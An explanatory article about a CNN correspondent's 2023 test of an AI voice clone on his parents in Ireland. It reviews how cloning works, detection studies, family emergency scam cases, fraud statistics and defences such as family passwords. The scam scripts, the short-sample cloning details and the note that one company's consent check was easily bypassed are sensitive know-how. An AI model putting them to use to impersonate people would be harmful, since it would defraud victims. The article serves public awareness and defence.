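# Donie O'Sullivan's CNN test of an AI clone of their own voice on family in Ireland

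## How the voice was cloned and the call arranged

In March 2023 the CNN correspondent Donie O'Sullivan used an online AI service to make a *voice clone* of themselves, a synthetic voice that AI software generates from a recording of a person to sound like them. O'Sullivan then used it to call their parents in Ireland, and CNN filmed the call for a report on how easily anyone could clone a voice. The parents noticed something odd but carried on the conversation.

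According to the Irish Examiner's *CNN's Donie O'Sullivan tricks parents with AI in hilarious news segment*, O'Sullivan comes from County Kerry and has worked for CNN since 2016, reporting largely on social media and online misinformation. O'Sullivan made the voice clones and played them to Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who specializes in digital forensics, the study of whether images, video and sound are genuine. Farid sat beside O'Sullivan during the call and talked about the risks, having made similar points for some weeks. In *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, written for the Associated Press, Lajka (2023) quoted Farid on how developers were releasing such tools: "let's put it on the internet and see what happens next."

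The earliest known airing was on 8 March 2023, in the 8 p.m. hour (New York time) of CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2023). *CNN Tonight* repeated the piece at 11 p.m. and added a studio discussion. On 9 March it ran on at least three more CNN programmes: *First Move*, *Connect the World* (2023) and *Isa Soares Tonight*. *CNN This Morning* used a clip as a teaser on 12 March. On 31 March *CNN 10*, the network's programme for school students, showed a version that left out a bleeped insult in Anderson Cooper's cloned voice. CNN's transcripts were produced in a rush and differ in small ways. For example, the earliest appears to swap some of Farid's lines with O'Sullivan's.

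### How a voice clone works

On air, O'Sullivan called the tool only "an AI audio service". The news site Mediaite called it an "AI voice generator" in *CNN's Donie O'Sullivan Fakes Out His Own Parents in Creepy Demonstration*. Several products fitted those descriptions by then. Lajka had written about one of them, ElevenLabs, whose users uploaded a few minutes of audio and typed the words they wanted to hear. The Associated Press had used a free online alternative to imitate two film actors. Neither CNN nor Mediaite named the product O'Sullivan used, so how it worked internally is unknown, although the general method was public.

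Two months before the broadcast, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) described VALL-E, a Microsoft text-to-speech system. From a three-second sample, it can read typed words aloud in a voice it was not trained on.

The process starts with a codec, a type of program used to compress sound for transmission. The codec divides each second of the sample into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight numbers, each with 1,024 possible values. Three seconds of speech become a grid of 225 by 8. The first number in each slice captures coarse properties, including much of what identifies the speaker, and the other seven add finer detail. Separately, the software breaks the typed text into phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. A language model, similar in design to the models behind chatbots, then generates a new grid that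 fits both the phonemes and the sample. The codec then runs in reverse to turn the new grid into sound.

Wang and colleagues trained the model to maximise p(C | x, C̃), the probability of the new speech C given the phonemes x and the sample C̃. In one test, they withheld the sample from the part of the model that generates the first number in each slice. The share of words that came out wrong stayed at 5.9 per cent, but the likeness to the speaker, measured with voice-recognition software on a scale from -1 to 1, fell from 0.585 to 0.236. (Two genuine recordings of the same person scored 0.754 on average.) The model therefore takes the words from the text and the voice from the sample, so the user of a clone can make it say anything they can type.

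### How much audio a clone needs

In the filmed piece, O'Sullivan spoke of uploading "just a few minutes" of each voice. In the studio, O'Sullivan gave lower figures, telling Cooper that the clone of Cooper's voice had taken "a minute or two of audio" and saying on *CNN Tonight* that about a minute was enough. On *Connect the World*, O'Sullivan cited Farid as saying that a fake that realistic would have required hours of Cooper's speech two to four years earlier.

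Research broadly supports Farid, with one qualification. According to Wang and colleagues, experimental systems could imitate a speaker from three seconds of audio as early as 2018, but quality dropped sharply for voices unlike those in their training data. Good synthetic speech usually required dozens of hours of recordings from a single speaker, or hundreds of hours from many. VALL-E's developers instead trained it on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, so most of the recordings needed to copy someone's voice came from other people.

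A longer sample still helps. On one set of test speakers, VALL-E's likeness score rose from 0.382 with three seconds of audio to 0.484 with ten. O'Sullivan's recording was much longer, at a minute or two, though a commercial service may have used the audio differently.

Samples could not get much shorter after that, and the larger change since 2023 has been in quality. *VALL-E 2* (2024) presented Microsoft's successor system as the first of its kind to reach "human parity". By October 2026, according to *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026), recent models were producing clones that software rated as at least as close to the original speaker as genuine recordings. But the same paper cites a test in which speakers told real recordings of themselves from synthetic ones with 87 per cent accuracy, mainly by accent and by prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Commercial developers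 have also been working on expression. ElevenLabs' *A voice lost, now educating visitors to Windsor Castle*, about a headteacher who lost the power of speech to motor neurone disease, advertises the company's Eleven v4 as its "most emotive model yet".

### Cooper, Blitzer and the Irish accent

O'Sullivan also cloned the voices of two CNN anchors, Anderson Cooper and Wolf Blitzer, and played them to Farid before calling home. The Cooper clone introduced the visit to Berkeley and insulted O'Sullivan, but at the end of the piece called O'Sullivan "probably the best in the business". The Blitzer clone welcomed Farid to Blitzer's programme, *The Situation Room*. Farid thought both clones were good and, when told that the Cooper insult was AI, asked whether it really was.

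O'Sullivan said in the piece that the technology "did struggle with my Irish accent" and that the clone of Anderson Cooper's voice came out better because "Anderson doesn't have a stupid Irish accent". During the call, O'Sullivan's mother remarked that the voice sounded American.

CNN did not establish why, but the most likely cause is the speech that the service's developers used to train its model. A short sample contains only some of the sounds and rhythms a person uses, so the model has to fill in the rest from patterns in its training data. If that data contained a lot of American English and very little Irish English, the parts it filled in would tend to sound American.

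VALL-E had a related weakness with varied accents. Listeners rated its clones of audiobook readers 4.38 out of 5 for likeness, against 4.5 for genuine recordings. For a second group of speakers, with more varied accents, the clones scored 3.81 against 4.29, so the gap grew from 0.12 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues attributed the poorer result partly to limited coverage of "accent speakers" in the training data.

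Speech researchers had few recordings of Irish English at the time. *Modelling low-resource accents without accent-specific TTS frontend* (2023) describes an attempt to synthesise the accent using 25,000 recorded utterances by a British speaker and additional recordings by Irish speakers. Listeners rated how similar the synthetic accent was to those of particular Irish speakers, giving it about 51 points, compared with 53 for a different, real Irish speaker. Software could evidently learn the accent from suitable recordings, but it is unclear whether the service O'Sullivan used had enough of them.

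Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) later gathered more direct evidence on commercial products in *It's not a representation of me*. They cloned the voices of 26 people from one-minute recordings, using ElevenLabs and a rival, Speechify, and interviewed each person about the results. Eight said that Speechify had neutralised their accent, and five, including British and Australian speakers, said it had given them the wrong one. Fewer complained of a wrong accent from ElevenLabs. The problem was worse with the companies' ready-made voices. Only 12 per cent of listeners with Indian accents agreed that ElevenLabs' "Indian" voices sounded Indian, and none of the Australian listeners recognised its "Australian" ones. Most heard American or British speech instead.

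These results make the explanation plausible but do not settle it. Michel and colleagues tested no Irish speakers, and they did their interviews in 2024, with newer software than O'Sullivan could have used. In their separate survey of 250 people, ratings of how well clones reproduced an accent varied little between accents. American voices also do not always score highest. In *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of current cloning models, the Higgs model scored slightly higher on likeness for speakers from England (0.54) than for Americans (0.52), although such scores measure the voice as a whole and can miss a changed accent.

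O'Sullivan did not say which recordings were used to make the clone. If they came from broadcasts to an American audience, the speech in them may already have differed from the way O'Sullivan talks to family. The technology also had problems besides accent. The producers of *CNN Tonight* cloned the voice of the programme's American host, Alisyn Camerota, and used it to ask O'Sullivan questions. One guest said the voice sounded like Camerota but the delivery did not. Camerota found it slightly too high and robotic, and O'Sullivan pointed to the pacing.

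Accents are still difficult to clone in 2026. *Singlish, Can or Not?* (2026) reports that two current models, Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3, fail to reproduce a Singapore English accent from a sample. Dubbing has the opposite problem, because the accent of the original recording can carry over into speech in another language. Cho and Lee (2026) try to prevent this in *Accent Analogy Guidance*.

### Placing the call

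According to Mediaite, O'Sullivan called home on a mobile phone with the speaker on and used the clone to speak. CNN edited the conversation for television, and O'Sullivan posted a longer cut on Twitter. The transcripts therefore don't reliably measure how long O'Sullivan's parents waited for each reply.

The call had pauses because the clone's replies had to be typed. O'Sullivan told Cooper that once the service had the audio, "you could immediately start typing" words for the voice to speak. A person on the phone normally starts to answer within a fraction of a second, but someone using a typed clone has to wait for the other speaker to finish, decide on an answer, type it, and wait for the software to generate and play the sound. The clone's longest line on air, about having finished filming and leaving for the airport, is 14 words long and would take about 20 seconds to type at 40 words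 a minute. O'Sullivan's mother attributed the lag to a delay on the line.

Preparing lines in advance shortens the gaps but makes the conversation less flexible. O'Sullivan did not say on air whether any lines had been prepared, but the clone gave both parents the airport line in almost the same words, a repetition that Julia Chatterley, the host of *First Move*, noticed. Its other lines in the broadcast version of the call were mostly greetings and questions, which depend little on what the other person has just said. When O'Sullivan's father asked how things were, the clone asked him the same thing. When he asked about the return to New York, the clone next asked, in the broadcast version, whether Kerry were playing that weekend.

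A typed clone also cannot easily interrupt, laugh at the right moment, or make the small noises that show someone is listening. It cannot change its tone mid-sentence because the listener sounds worried. By the time Michel and colleagues were writing, synthetic voice services had expanded into live conversation with AI assistants, in which software composes the replies and nobody has to type.

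## What the parents noticed and what the call shows

### The call in order

O'Sullivan's mother answered the phone. The clone greeted her as "mom", and she replied to O'Sullivan by name and asked how things were. After the clone said it had finished filming and was going to the airport, she said there seemed to be a delay on the phone. She did not pursue it, and when the clone asked to say a quick hello to O'Sullivan's father, she handed the phone over.

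The father also greeted O'Sullivan by name. The clone repeated the airport line, and the father asked about the return to New York. The clone then asked whether Kerry, the county's Gaelic football team, were playing that weekend, and he said they were playing Tyrone on Sunday. O'Sullivan says in the narration that the two went on to talk about the match, but CNN broadcast only that exchange. O'Sullivan then promised to call him later and asked him to put the mother back on. The transcripts attribute this line to O'Sullivan, not the clone, so the father apparently heard the real voice before anyone explained the trick.

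CNN opened its report with the admission. After the greetings, the clone asks the mother whether its voice sounds different. She says she has just told someone else in the family that Donie sounds "so American". The clone tells her that a computer made the voice, and she asks, "Are you serious?"

This exchange probably came at the end of the call, although CNN did not say so. O'Sullivan says in the narration that he has to "come clean", and viewers next hear the request to speak to the mother again. She had also discussed the voice with someone else, most likely while her husband had the phone. Her remark about the delay would make little sense if she had already known about the computer. The editors seem to have joined the greeting from the start of the call to the admission from the end. If so, the mother had noticed the accent before the clone asked about it.

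The transcripts of CNN's *Connect the World* and *Isa Soares Tonight* (2023) are the best guides to the exact wording. Their versions of the call match almost word for word, down to the inaudible passages, so they are probably one transcript used twice and cannot confirm each other. CNN's *First Move* transcript is much worse. It renders the mother's remark about the accent as "don't eat American" and labels the clone's lines with O'Sullivan's name, so a reader could think she was talking to the real O'Sullivan throughout. Four of the transcripts give Farid's reaction to the call as "This is not classic", but the two better ones have "Is this not classic?", which fits the laughter that followed.

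### What the parents made of the voice

O'Sullivan said on air that the parents "knew something was off" but "still fell for it". The mother said afterwards that the voice had been "a little tone lower" and very serious, as if Donie had something serious to say, and that her heart had been "hopping". The father said he had thought the voice was "very funny". He could have meant strange or amusing, and nobody asked him which. Farid summed up the call by saying that the mother thought something was wrong and the father thought everything was fine, but if the father meant strange, he was more troubled than Farid supposed.

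The press reports emphasised the second half of O'Sullivan's verdict. The Irish Examiner described the mother as "not realising" that she was talking to a computer and the father as "none the wiser", then added that both admitted thinking something was up. It also reported that both parents said the voice was lower and more American, but in the transcripts only the mother says so. Mediaite followed the order of the broadcast, so in its account the mother mentions the accent only when asked.

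These accounts are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between noticing something odd about a voice, doubting whose voice it is, and doing what the caller wants.

The mother clearly noticed something. She mentioned the delay during the call, and she probably mentioned the accent to a relative before O'Sullivan told her about the computer. Her comments on the pitch and the seriousness, and the father's on the "funny" voice, are weaker evidence because both parents made them after being told, and knowing this could have influenced what they remembered.

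Nothing in the broadcast suggests that either parent doubted who was calling. The mother seems to have had an ordinary explanation for everything she noticed: the phone was causing the delay, Donie had picked up an American accent, and Donie had bad news. Her surprise at the admission fits this.

People in laboratory tests can also hear a difference without concluding that a voice is fake. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that they suspected were synthetic. The participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic recordings, yet their ratings of how mechanical, expressive or clear the speech was differed between genuine and synthetic recordings. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI-generated voices, but the listeners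 got no better at identifying them.

In the broadcast call, the clone asked only to speak to the father, and the mother agreed. It did not ask for money, so it is unknown whether the parents would have sent any. In the studio afterwards, Anderson Cooper imagined a caller using a cloned voice to tell a mother that her child was in trouble and needed a wire transfer. A parent who already feared bad news might have been quicker to help. But a request for money also gives people a reason to ask questions, and the clone would have answered them slowly because its replies had to be typed.

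### How much one call can show

Two listeners are too few to estimate precisely how often parents would fail to recognise a clone like this one. Even if only 22 per cent would fail, two parents chosen at random would both fail about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). These two were also not independent, because the father took the phone from someone who had already accepted the caller as Donie.

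CNN also showed no comparison call made the same way in O'Sullivan's real voice, so it is unclear how much of what the mother noticed was due to the clone. International calls often have delays, and parents might well tease a child who works in New York about sounding American. The parents may also have voiced doubts that CNN cut.

Several circumstances helped the clone. Mediaite described O'Sullivan using their own mobile phone, so the parents' phone may have displayed a familiar name or number. CNN did not say whether it did, or whether the mother looked. A mother who hears "Hi, mom" is also likely to assume the caller is one of her children. O'Sullivan also knew the family and could pick a subject that would keep the father talking.

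The clone got through the conversation even though O'Sullivan's mother thought it sounded American, unusually low and slow to respond. The call is therefore better evidence of how much people will overlook in a plausible caller than of how well software could copy a voice in March 2023.

### Other tests on people who knew the speaker

Other journalists soon tried similar experiments, some of which tested things O'Sullivan's had not. In April 2023 the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee played family members recordings of Lee's real voice and a cloned one, and asked which were which. Lee's mother could not tell them apart. Because the test included real speech, it could also show whether relatives mistook Lee's real voice for the clone. But Lee's relatives knew that some of the recordings were fake and were listening for them, unlike O'Sullivan's parents.

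In May 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed a test in which a voice clone did ask for something. Rachel Tobac, a security specialist who tests organisations by posing as an attacker, used a clone of the correspondent Sharyn Alfonsi's voice to call one of Alfonsi's colleagues and ask for Alfonsi's passport number. The colleague gave it. This was again one call to one listener, and the colleague's phone displayed Alfonsi's name.

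For the 2024 podcast *Shell Game*, another journalist, Evan Ratliff, avoided typing by connecting a voice clone to a chatbot that composed the replies. The clone held live conversations with strangers, friends and family, and only some of them realized they were talking to software. The chatbot could answer faster than a person typing, but its wording, as well as the sound of the voice, could make people who knew Ratliff suspicious.

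### How well listeners detect clones

Two years after sitting beside O'Sullivan, Farid published a much larger test in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The researchers used recordings of 220 native English speakers living in the United States and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs from two of the speaker's recordings. The clips averaged about five seconds, and 604 people recruited online listened to them.

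Of these, 304 heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be synthetic. For pairs of real recordings from two different people, the researchers chose voices that sounded alike.

| Pair of clips | Median share judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
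| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |
| A real recording and a clone of someone else | 3.6% |

The low figures for different people show that listeners were not answering "same" out of habit. But the clones were imperfect, since only 27 per cent of listeners matched every clone to its original, while 59 per cent matched every pair of real recordings of one person.

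The other 300 listeners heard two examples each of real and AI-generated voices, then judged clips one at a time as real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones. On average, listeners correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. At those rates, about 37 per cent of the clips they judged real would have been clones.

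Barrington and colleagues used separate groups of listeners for the two tasks, so their study does not show that the people who matched a clone to its original would also have failed to recognise it as synthetic. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a paper on voices as evidence of identity, wrongly attributes both results to "the same listeners".

Listeners were more accurate when clips were longer and when the speech was spontaneous rather than read aloud. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 56.7 per cent for scripted clips, 76.7 per cent for unscripted ones and 83.3 per cent for clips that combined the two. With only 25 clips, the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity, but they suggested that people could test a caller by asking open-ended questions and keeping the conversation going. In the broadcast version of O'Sullivan's call,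 the clone never said more than two short sentences at a time, so his parents had little speech to judge.

Listeners in both groups cited inflection most often as the clue they used. Among listeners who matched pairs of voices, the best performers mentioned accent more often than the worst, so O'Sullivan's mother had picked up on a useful clue. Listeners also often cited background noise, but the researchers found that it did not affect accuracy.

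Other studies have found broadly similar figures. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 of them in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* and found that many put accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, found an average of 62 per cent, but it had only eight results for audio and a wide margin of error.

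The largest test so far is *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), in which 1,768 people judged recordings from 138 speech systems. They identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9 per cent in a comparable 2021 study, but accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Listeners had apparently become more suspicious of all recordings without getting better at detecting fakes. Fakes from commercial services and systems built on language models were the hardest to detect, with accuracy between 61.3 and 65.9 per cent.

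Participants in these tests knew that some voices might be fake, whereas O'Sullivan's parents had no reason to suspect one. Barrington and colleagues point out that people who are not concentrating on a voice may be easier to fool. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) makes a related criticism, that most studies use short, neutral clips with no context. Mild distraction may not be the main problem, however. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge real and cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task, and found no general loss of accuracy. The participants did better when they watched related news footage instead.

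### Whether knowing the speaker helps

Most of these studies used strangers' voices, whereas O'Sullivan's parents knew the real voice very well, which should be an advantage. Using real speech, Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found in *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* that the brain represents the voices of people a listener knows personally in finer detail.

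There is some evidence that people notice flaws in a clone of a voice they know. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character a cloned voice familiar to the participants. Seventeen students heard their lecturer's voice, and 65 other people heard the voice of an online content creator they followed. The researchers tested whether people would attribute the speaker's personality to the character, and they mostly did not. In written comments, the creators' followers often recognised the voice but pointed out how it differed from the original. Five comments described the unfamiliar comparison voice as natural or pleasant, while only one described the familiar voice that way. These are small numbers, and the character's stiff face may have made people more critical.

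An experiment described by Gohsen and colleagues suggests the opposite. The researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew, and only 37 per cent of responses correctly identified the clone. Participants could also answer "no idea", which may have lowered the score below the level of guessing without anyone being fooled.

Familiarity with a voice could make a clone easier or harder to detect. Someone who knows a voice well has more to compare a clone with, but may also recognise the speaker so quickly that they blame any flaws on something else, such as a bad line or bad news. To find out which effect is stronger on the phone, researchers would have to call people unannounced in a relative's real and cloned voices, and none of these studies did that.

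## The warning about scam calls, checked against later cases

### The warnings on air

Anderson Cooper suggested that a fake call could ask a mother to wire money. O'Sullivan agreed, and told CNN viewers that Vice had used a cloned voice to break into a bank account. The account belonged to Joseph Cox, the journalist who ran the test. In February 2023 Cox called the automated phone line of Lloyds Bank, a British bank that let customers identify themselves by voice, and played a clone speaking the required phrase. The clone and Cox's date of birth were enough to get access to the account's balances and recent payments. This test differed from a call to a parent, who can ask questions, because the clone only had to pass a software voice check.

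Later that night, on *CNN Tonight*, Jennifer Kingson of the news site Axios said that criminals were already using the technology. Kingson said some copied a chief executive's voice from an earnings call, a YouTube video or a TED talk, then phoned someone who controlled the company's money and demanded an immediate transfer. Others copied a grandchild's voice and called the grandparent, claiming to be injured and in need of money. The second scheme is a *family emergency scam*, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as someone acting for them, and asks for money at once.

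Voice-cloning fraud against companies was at least four years old by then. *Beware of New Voice Cloning Technology Scams* (2020), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, cites a Wall Street Journal report that thieves used a cloned voice in 2019 to take more than $200,000 from a British energy firm.

### Whether the clues of 2023 still help

When the host, Alisyn Camerota, asked how to recognise a fake, O'Sullivan listed odd pacing and a tinny or robotic sound, but added that this was the case "at the moment". These clues are much less useful in 2026. Phone lines make every voice somewhat tinny, and the best clones no longer sound robotic.

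The odd pacing in O'Sullivan's test came partly from typing, which a caller can now avoid. Senator Maggie Hassan's letters to cloning companies, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, cite work by the security firm NCC Group on real-time voice cloning. With such software, a scammer speaks normally and the listener hears someone else's voice with the scammer's own timing, hesitations and laughter.

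It isn't safe to trust a caller just because the voice sounds natural, though an odd sound is still a good reason to check who is calling. In many reported scams, the listener also has very little to judge, because the supposed relative sobs only a few sentences before a "lawyer" takes over, and people expect a sobbing voice to sound unusual.

### Four reported cases

Jennifer DeStefano's call came on 20 January 2023, almost seven weeks before O'Sullivan's report aired. According to CNN's *'Mom, these bad men have me'* (2023), DeStefano answered an unknown number outside a dance studio in Scottsdale, Arizona, and heard a girl sobbing and screaming that she had "messed up". A man then said he had DeStefano's 15-year-old daughter, Brianna, who was away training for a ski race. He demanded $1 million, then $50,000 when DeStefano said she did not have the money. Another mother called the emergency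 services, and the dispatcher immediately recognised the call as a common scam. DeStefano did not believe this until someone handed her a phone with Brianna on the line, and she paid nothing.

Police had not verified that the caller used AI. Hany Farid told CNN that, as far as Farid knew, software of the time could not reproduce the emotions of a terrified child, but did not rule it out.

The case most like O'Sullivan's test comes from County Mayo, where a mother thought she heard her son making an ordinary request. The Connaught Telegraph's *Son's voice cloned in scam call to mother in Mayo* (2024) reports that the caller said he needed €5,000 because he was changing apartments. She sent €3,000 and then another €1,000. When her bank queried the activity 24 hours later, she said she had spoken to her son. The fraud came to light when her real son rang.

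The newspaper got the story from a local councillor, Michael Burke, who had heard it from the mother. Burke said the fraudsters had copied the voice from a message on the son's phone, but the article does not explain how anyone established this.

In September 2024 scammers called Frank Shooster, a 70-year-old retired lawyer in Florida, whose son Jay was running for the state legislature. Frank told the Good News Network that he knew his son's voice immediately. The caller said he had broken his nose in a car accident, failed a breath test and was in police custody. A second man, posing as a lawyer, asked for $35,000 in bail, although Jay's posts on X, quoted in the Deccan Herald, give the sum as $30,000. Frank became suspicious when the "lawyer" told him to pay through a cryptocurrency machine in a supermarket. He hung up after his daughter told him about voice-cloning scams.

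Jay guessed that the scammers had used about 15 seconds of his voice from television. He had already warned his family about such scams, according to The Decoder's *Scammers use 15-second clip to create AI voice clone*, but they still nearly paid.

Sharon Brightwell, who lives near Tampa, paid scammers $15,000 after a phone call in July 2025. She heard what she believed was her daughter, April Munroe, crying and saying she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A supposed lawyer asked for the money in cash and told Brightwell not to tell the bank what it was for. According to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*, she put the cash in a box and gave it to a driver who came to the house. Another caller then said that the unborn baby had died and demanded $30,000. The fraud ended when Munroe, on a lunch break, texted her son, who was with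 Brightwell.

Munroe filed a police report, but accounts differ on the number the caller used. WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025) reports that the call came from a number that looked like Munroe's. In FOX 13 News' *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the caller said she was using a different number because the authorities had taken her phone. *Sharon Brightwell*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, describes the scam as "alleged".

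### How strong the evidence of cloning is

There is good reason to believe all four calls took place. In DeStefano's case, police released a recording of the call to emergency services. But there is no known recording of the supposed relative's voice from any of the four calls, so the main evidence for a clone is that a parent was sure of the voice. Brightwell said she knew her daughter's cry, and DeStefano said much the same.

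Parents were just as sure before cloning was easy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that a crying man called Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer, and claimed to be his son Brett. The man said he had injured a pregnant woman in an accident and was in custody, and Schildhorn nearly wired $9,000 for bail. "It was his voice, his cadence," Schildhorn said. Farid estimated that a realistic clone required hours of recorded speech at about that time. So either the scammers went to great trouble over a $9,000 fraud, or Schildhorn mistook another voice for his son's.

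The rest of the fraud does not depend on AI either. *AG Moody Announces Arrest of Six Fraudsters*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes an earlier group accused of taking nearly $250,000 from older people with a story very close to the one Brightwell heard. Victims put bail money in a box for a ride-share driver to collect. The callers told one victim, who had already paid $9,000, that a pregnant woman had miscarried and that the grandchild now needed another $18,000.

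Scammers may still have used a voice clone in any of the four cases, and a clone is more plausible in the later ones than in DeStefano's because cloning software had improved. The Mayo call is also harder to explain without one, since the caller was apparently calm and spoke long enough to arrange a payment. Even so, people have long fallen for human impostors, and a frightened parent may hear the voice they expect.

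### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It was the first in the series with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI received about a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. It counted 22,364 of them as AI-related, with losses of $893 million.

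| Type of complaint, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million |

The fraud on companies that Kingson described falls under business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending them money. Family emergency scams, Cooper's example, fall under confidence and romance fraud. The FBI calls them "distress" scams and puts the losses at just over $5 million, but does not make clear whether every case involved AI. On these figures, they account for well under one per cent of AI-related losses. Most of the losses came from investment fraud, where criminals use AI to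 write messages to victims and to fake celebrity endorsements.

The count of AI-related complaints is rough. The FBI counts any complaint that mentions AI, so the total includes people who only suspected a clone and may include people who invested in a fake scheme that claimed to use AI. It leaves out victims who never realised AI was involved, and the FBI acknowledges there are many. Victims without a recording usually cannot find out. The FBI did not separate cloned voices from AI-written text or fake video. Its tables for people over 60 show that it did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to report.

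The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, counts all impostor fraud, with or without AI. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, out of about $16 billion lost to all fraud (FTC, 2026). Scammers posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion, and those posing as government agencies took about $920 million. The remainder includes romance scams, and the agency gave no separate figure for people posing as relatives.

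Losses to impostors have risen by about a third since 2022, the year before O'Sullivan's test, when they were $2.6 billion. AI may have contributed, but much of this fraud involves no voice. The FTC attributed part of a 40 per cent rise in reports of government impostors to text messages about unpaid road tolls. About four in five people who reported an impostor lost nothing, according to Quartz (2026), and the median loss among the rest was $700, far less than Brightwell lost.

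All these figures leave out people who never complained. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* described reported losses as a fraction of the real ones. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimated that the true cost of online crime was about seven times what the FBI recorded, and put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The AI figure is almost exactly seven times the FBI's $893 million, so it appears to share the weaknesses of the FBI's count.

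Ireland has no known equivalent of the FBI's count, so it is unclear how unusual the Mayo case was.

### Three checks, applied to the CNN call

The simplest defence is to hang up and ring the relative on a number already saved in the phone. This works even against caller ID spoofing, in which a scammer makes a call display someone else's number, because a call back normally goes to the number's real owner. The main exception is a SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to transfer the number to another device.

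On the CNN call, this check might have failed because O'Sullivan was apparently using their own mobile. If the parents had called back, they would have reached the same phone, and the clone could have answered. If a stranger had made the call, the parents would have reached the real O'Sullivan, who could have told them it was a fake.

Scammers often give a reason why ringing back is pointless. Jay Shooster noted that a call from an unfamiliar number fitted the scammer's story that he was in jail without his phone. Even then, another relative or friend may know where the person is. In both the DeStefano and Brightwell cases, contact with the real daughter ended the fraud, but Brightwell had already paid.

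A family password, agreed in advance, does not depend on reaching anyone. An FBI spokesperson recommended one after DeStefano's experience, and suggested that parents tell a supposed kidnapper to ask the child for it. Brightwell's family gave similar advice. O'Sullivan would have known the password and could have typed it, so the CNN call could have tested this defence only if O'Sullivan had agreed not to use it. A stranger would have had to guess it or make an excuse. But someone has to remember to ask for the password, and DeStefano was too frightened to believe even the person telling her the call was a scam.

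Families without a password can ask a question that only the relative could answer. O'Sullivan could also have answered this correctly, after a pause to type, but a stranger probably could not. The question should not contain the answer, and the answer should not be available online, which rules out most birthdays, schools and pets' names.

The conversation about football shows why ordinary chat is a poor way to check who is calling. The clone asked about Kerry, but anyone could have learned that O'Sullivan came from there and guessed that a parent would talk about the team. The parents supplied the rest, including the name "Donie" and the details of the match, and the father did not press his own question about New York. A friendly conversation can give a scammer information while making the listener more confident that the caller is genuine.

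It can also help to question the payment. Frank Shooster did not doubt the voice, but he could not see what a cryptocurrency machine had to do with bail. The Mayo bank noticed the transfers without hearing the call, though only after the money had gone. Brightwell's caller said not to tell the bank, apparently because someone there might have recognised the scam.

### How cloning companies check consent

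Companies could also stop some scams earlier by refusing to clone a voice without its owner's permission. In March 2025 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports examined six of them: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, according to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

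ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required users to tick a box saying they had permission, NBC Miami reported. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers got around this easily. Descript had the strongest check, requiring a recording of the speaker reading a specific statement of consent. A scammer would rarely have such a recording, though they might be able to make one with another company's clone.

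Consumer Reports asked companies to add a technical check that the speaker had consented to the cloning. It also wanted them to detect and block phrases common in scams, according to Biometric Update. Blocking phrases could catch a request for bail money, but probably not the Mayo caller's story about changing apartments or a question about football.

A year later, the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) announced letters from Hassan to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reported that Hassan asked how the companies confirm consent, how many users they had flagged for breaking their rules, and how many of those they had caught before the software generated a voice. The answers would show whether the companies' checks prevent cloning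 or mostly detect it afterwards.

ElevenLabs told Axios that it blocks the cloning of celebrities and public figures and uses software and human reviewers to find violations. The other three did not immediately reply. ElevenLabs' block might now stop someone from cloning Anderson Cooper's voice, as O'Sullivan did, but it would do little for the people whose voices scammers copy in family emergency scams, most of whom are not famous.

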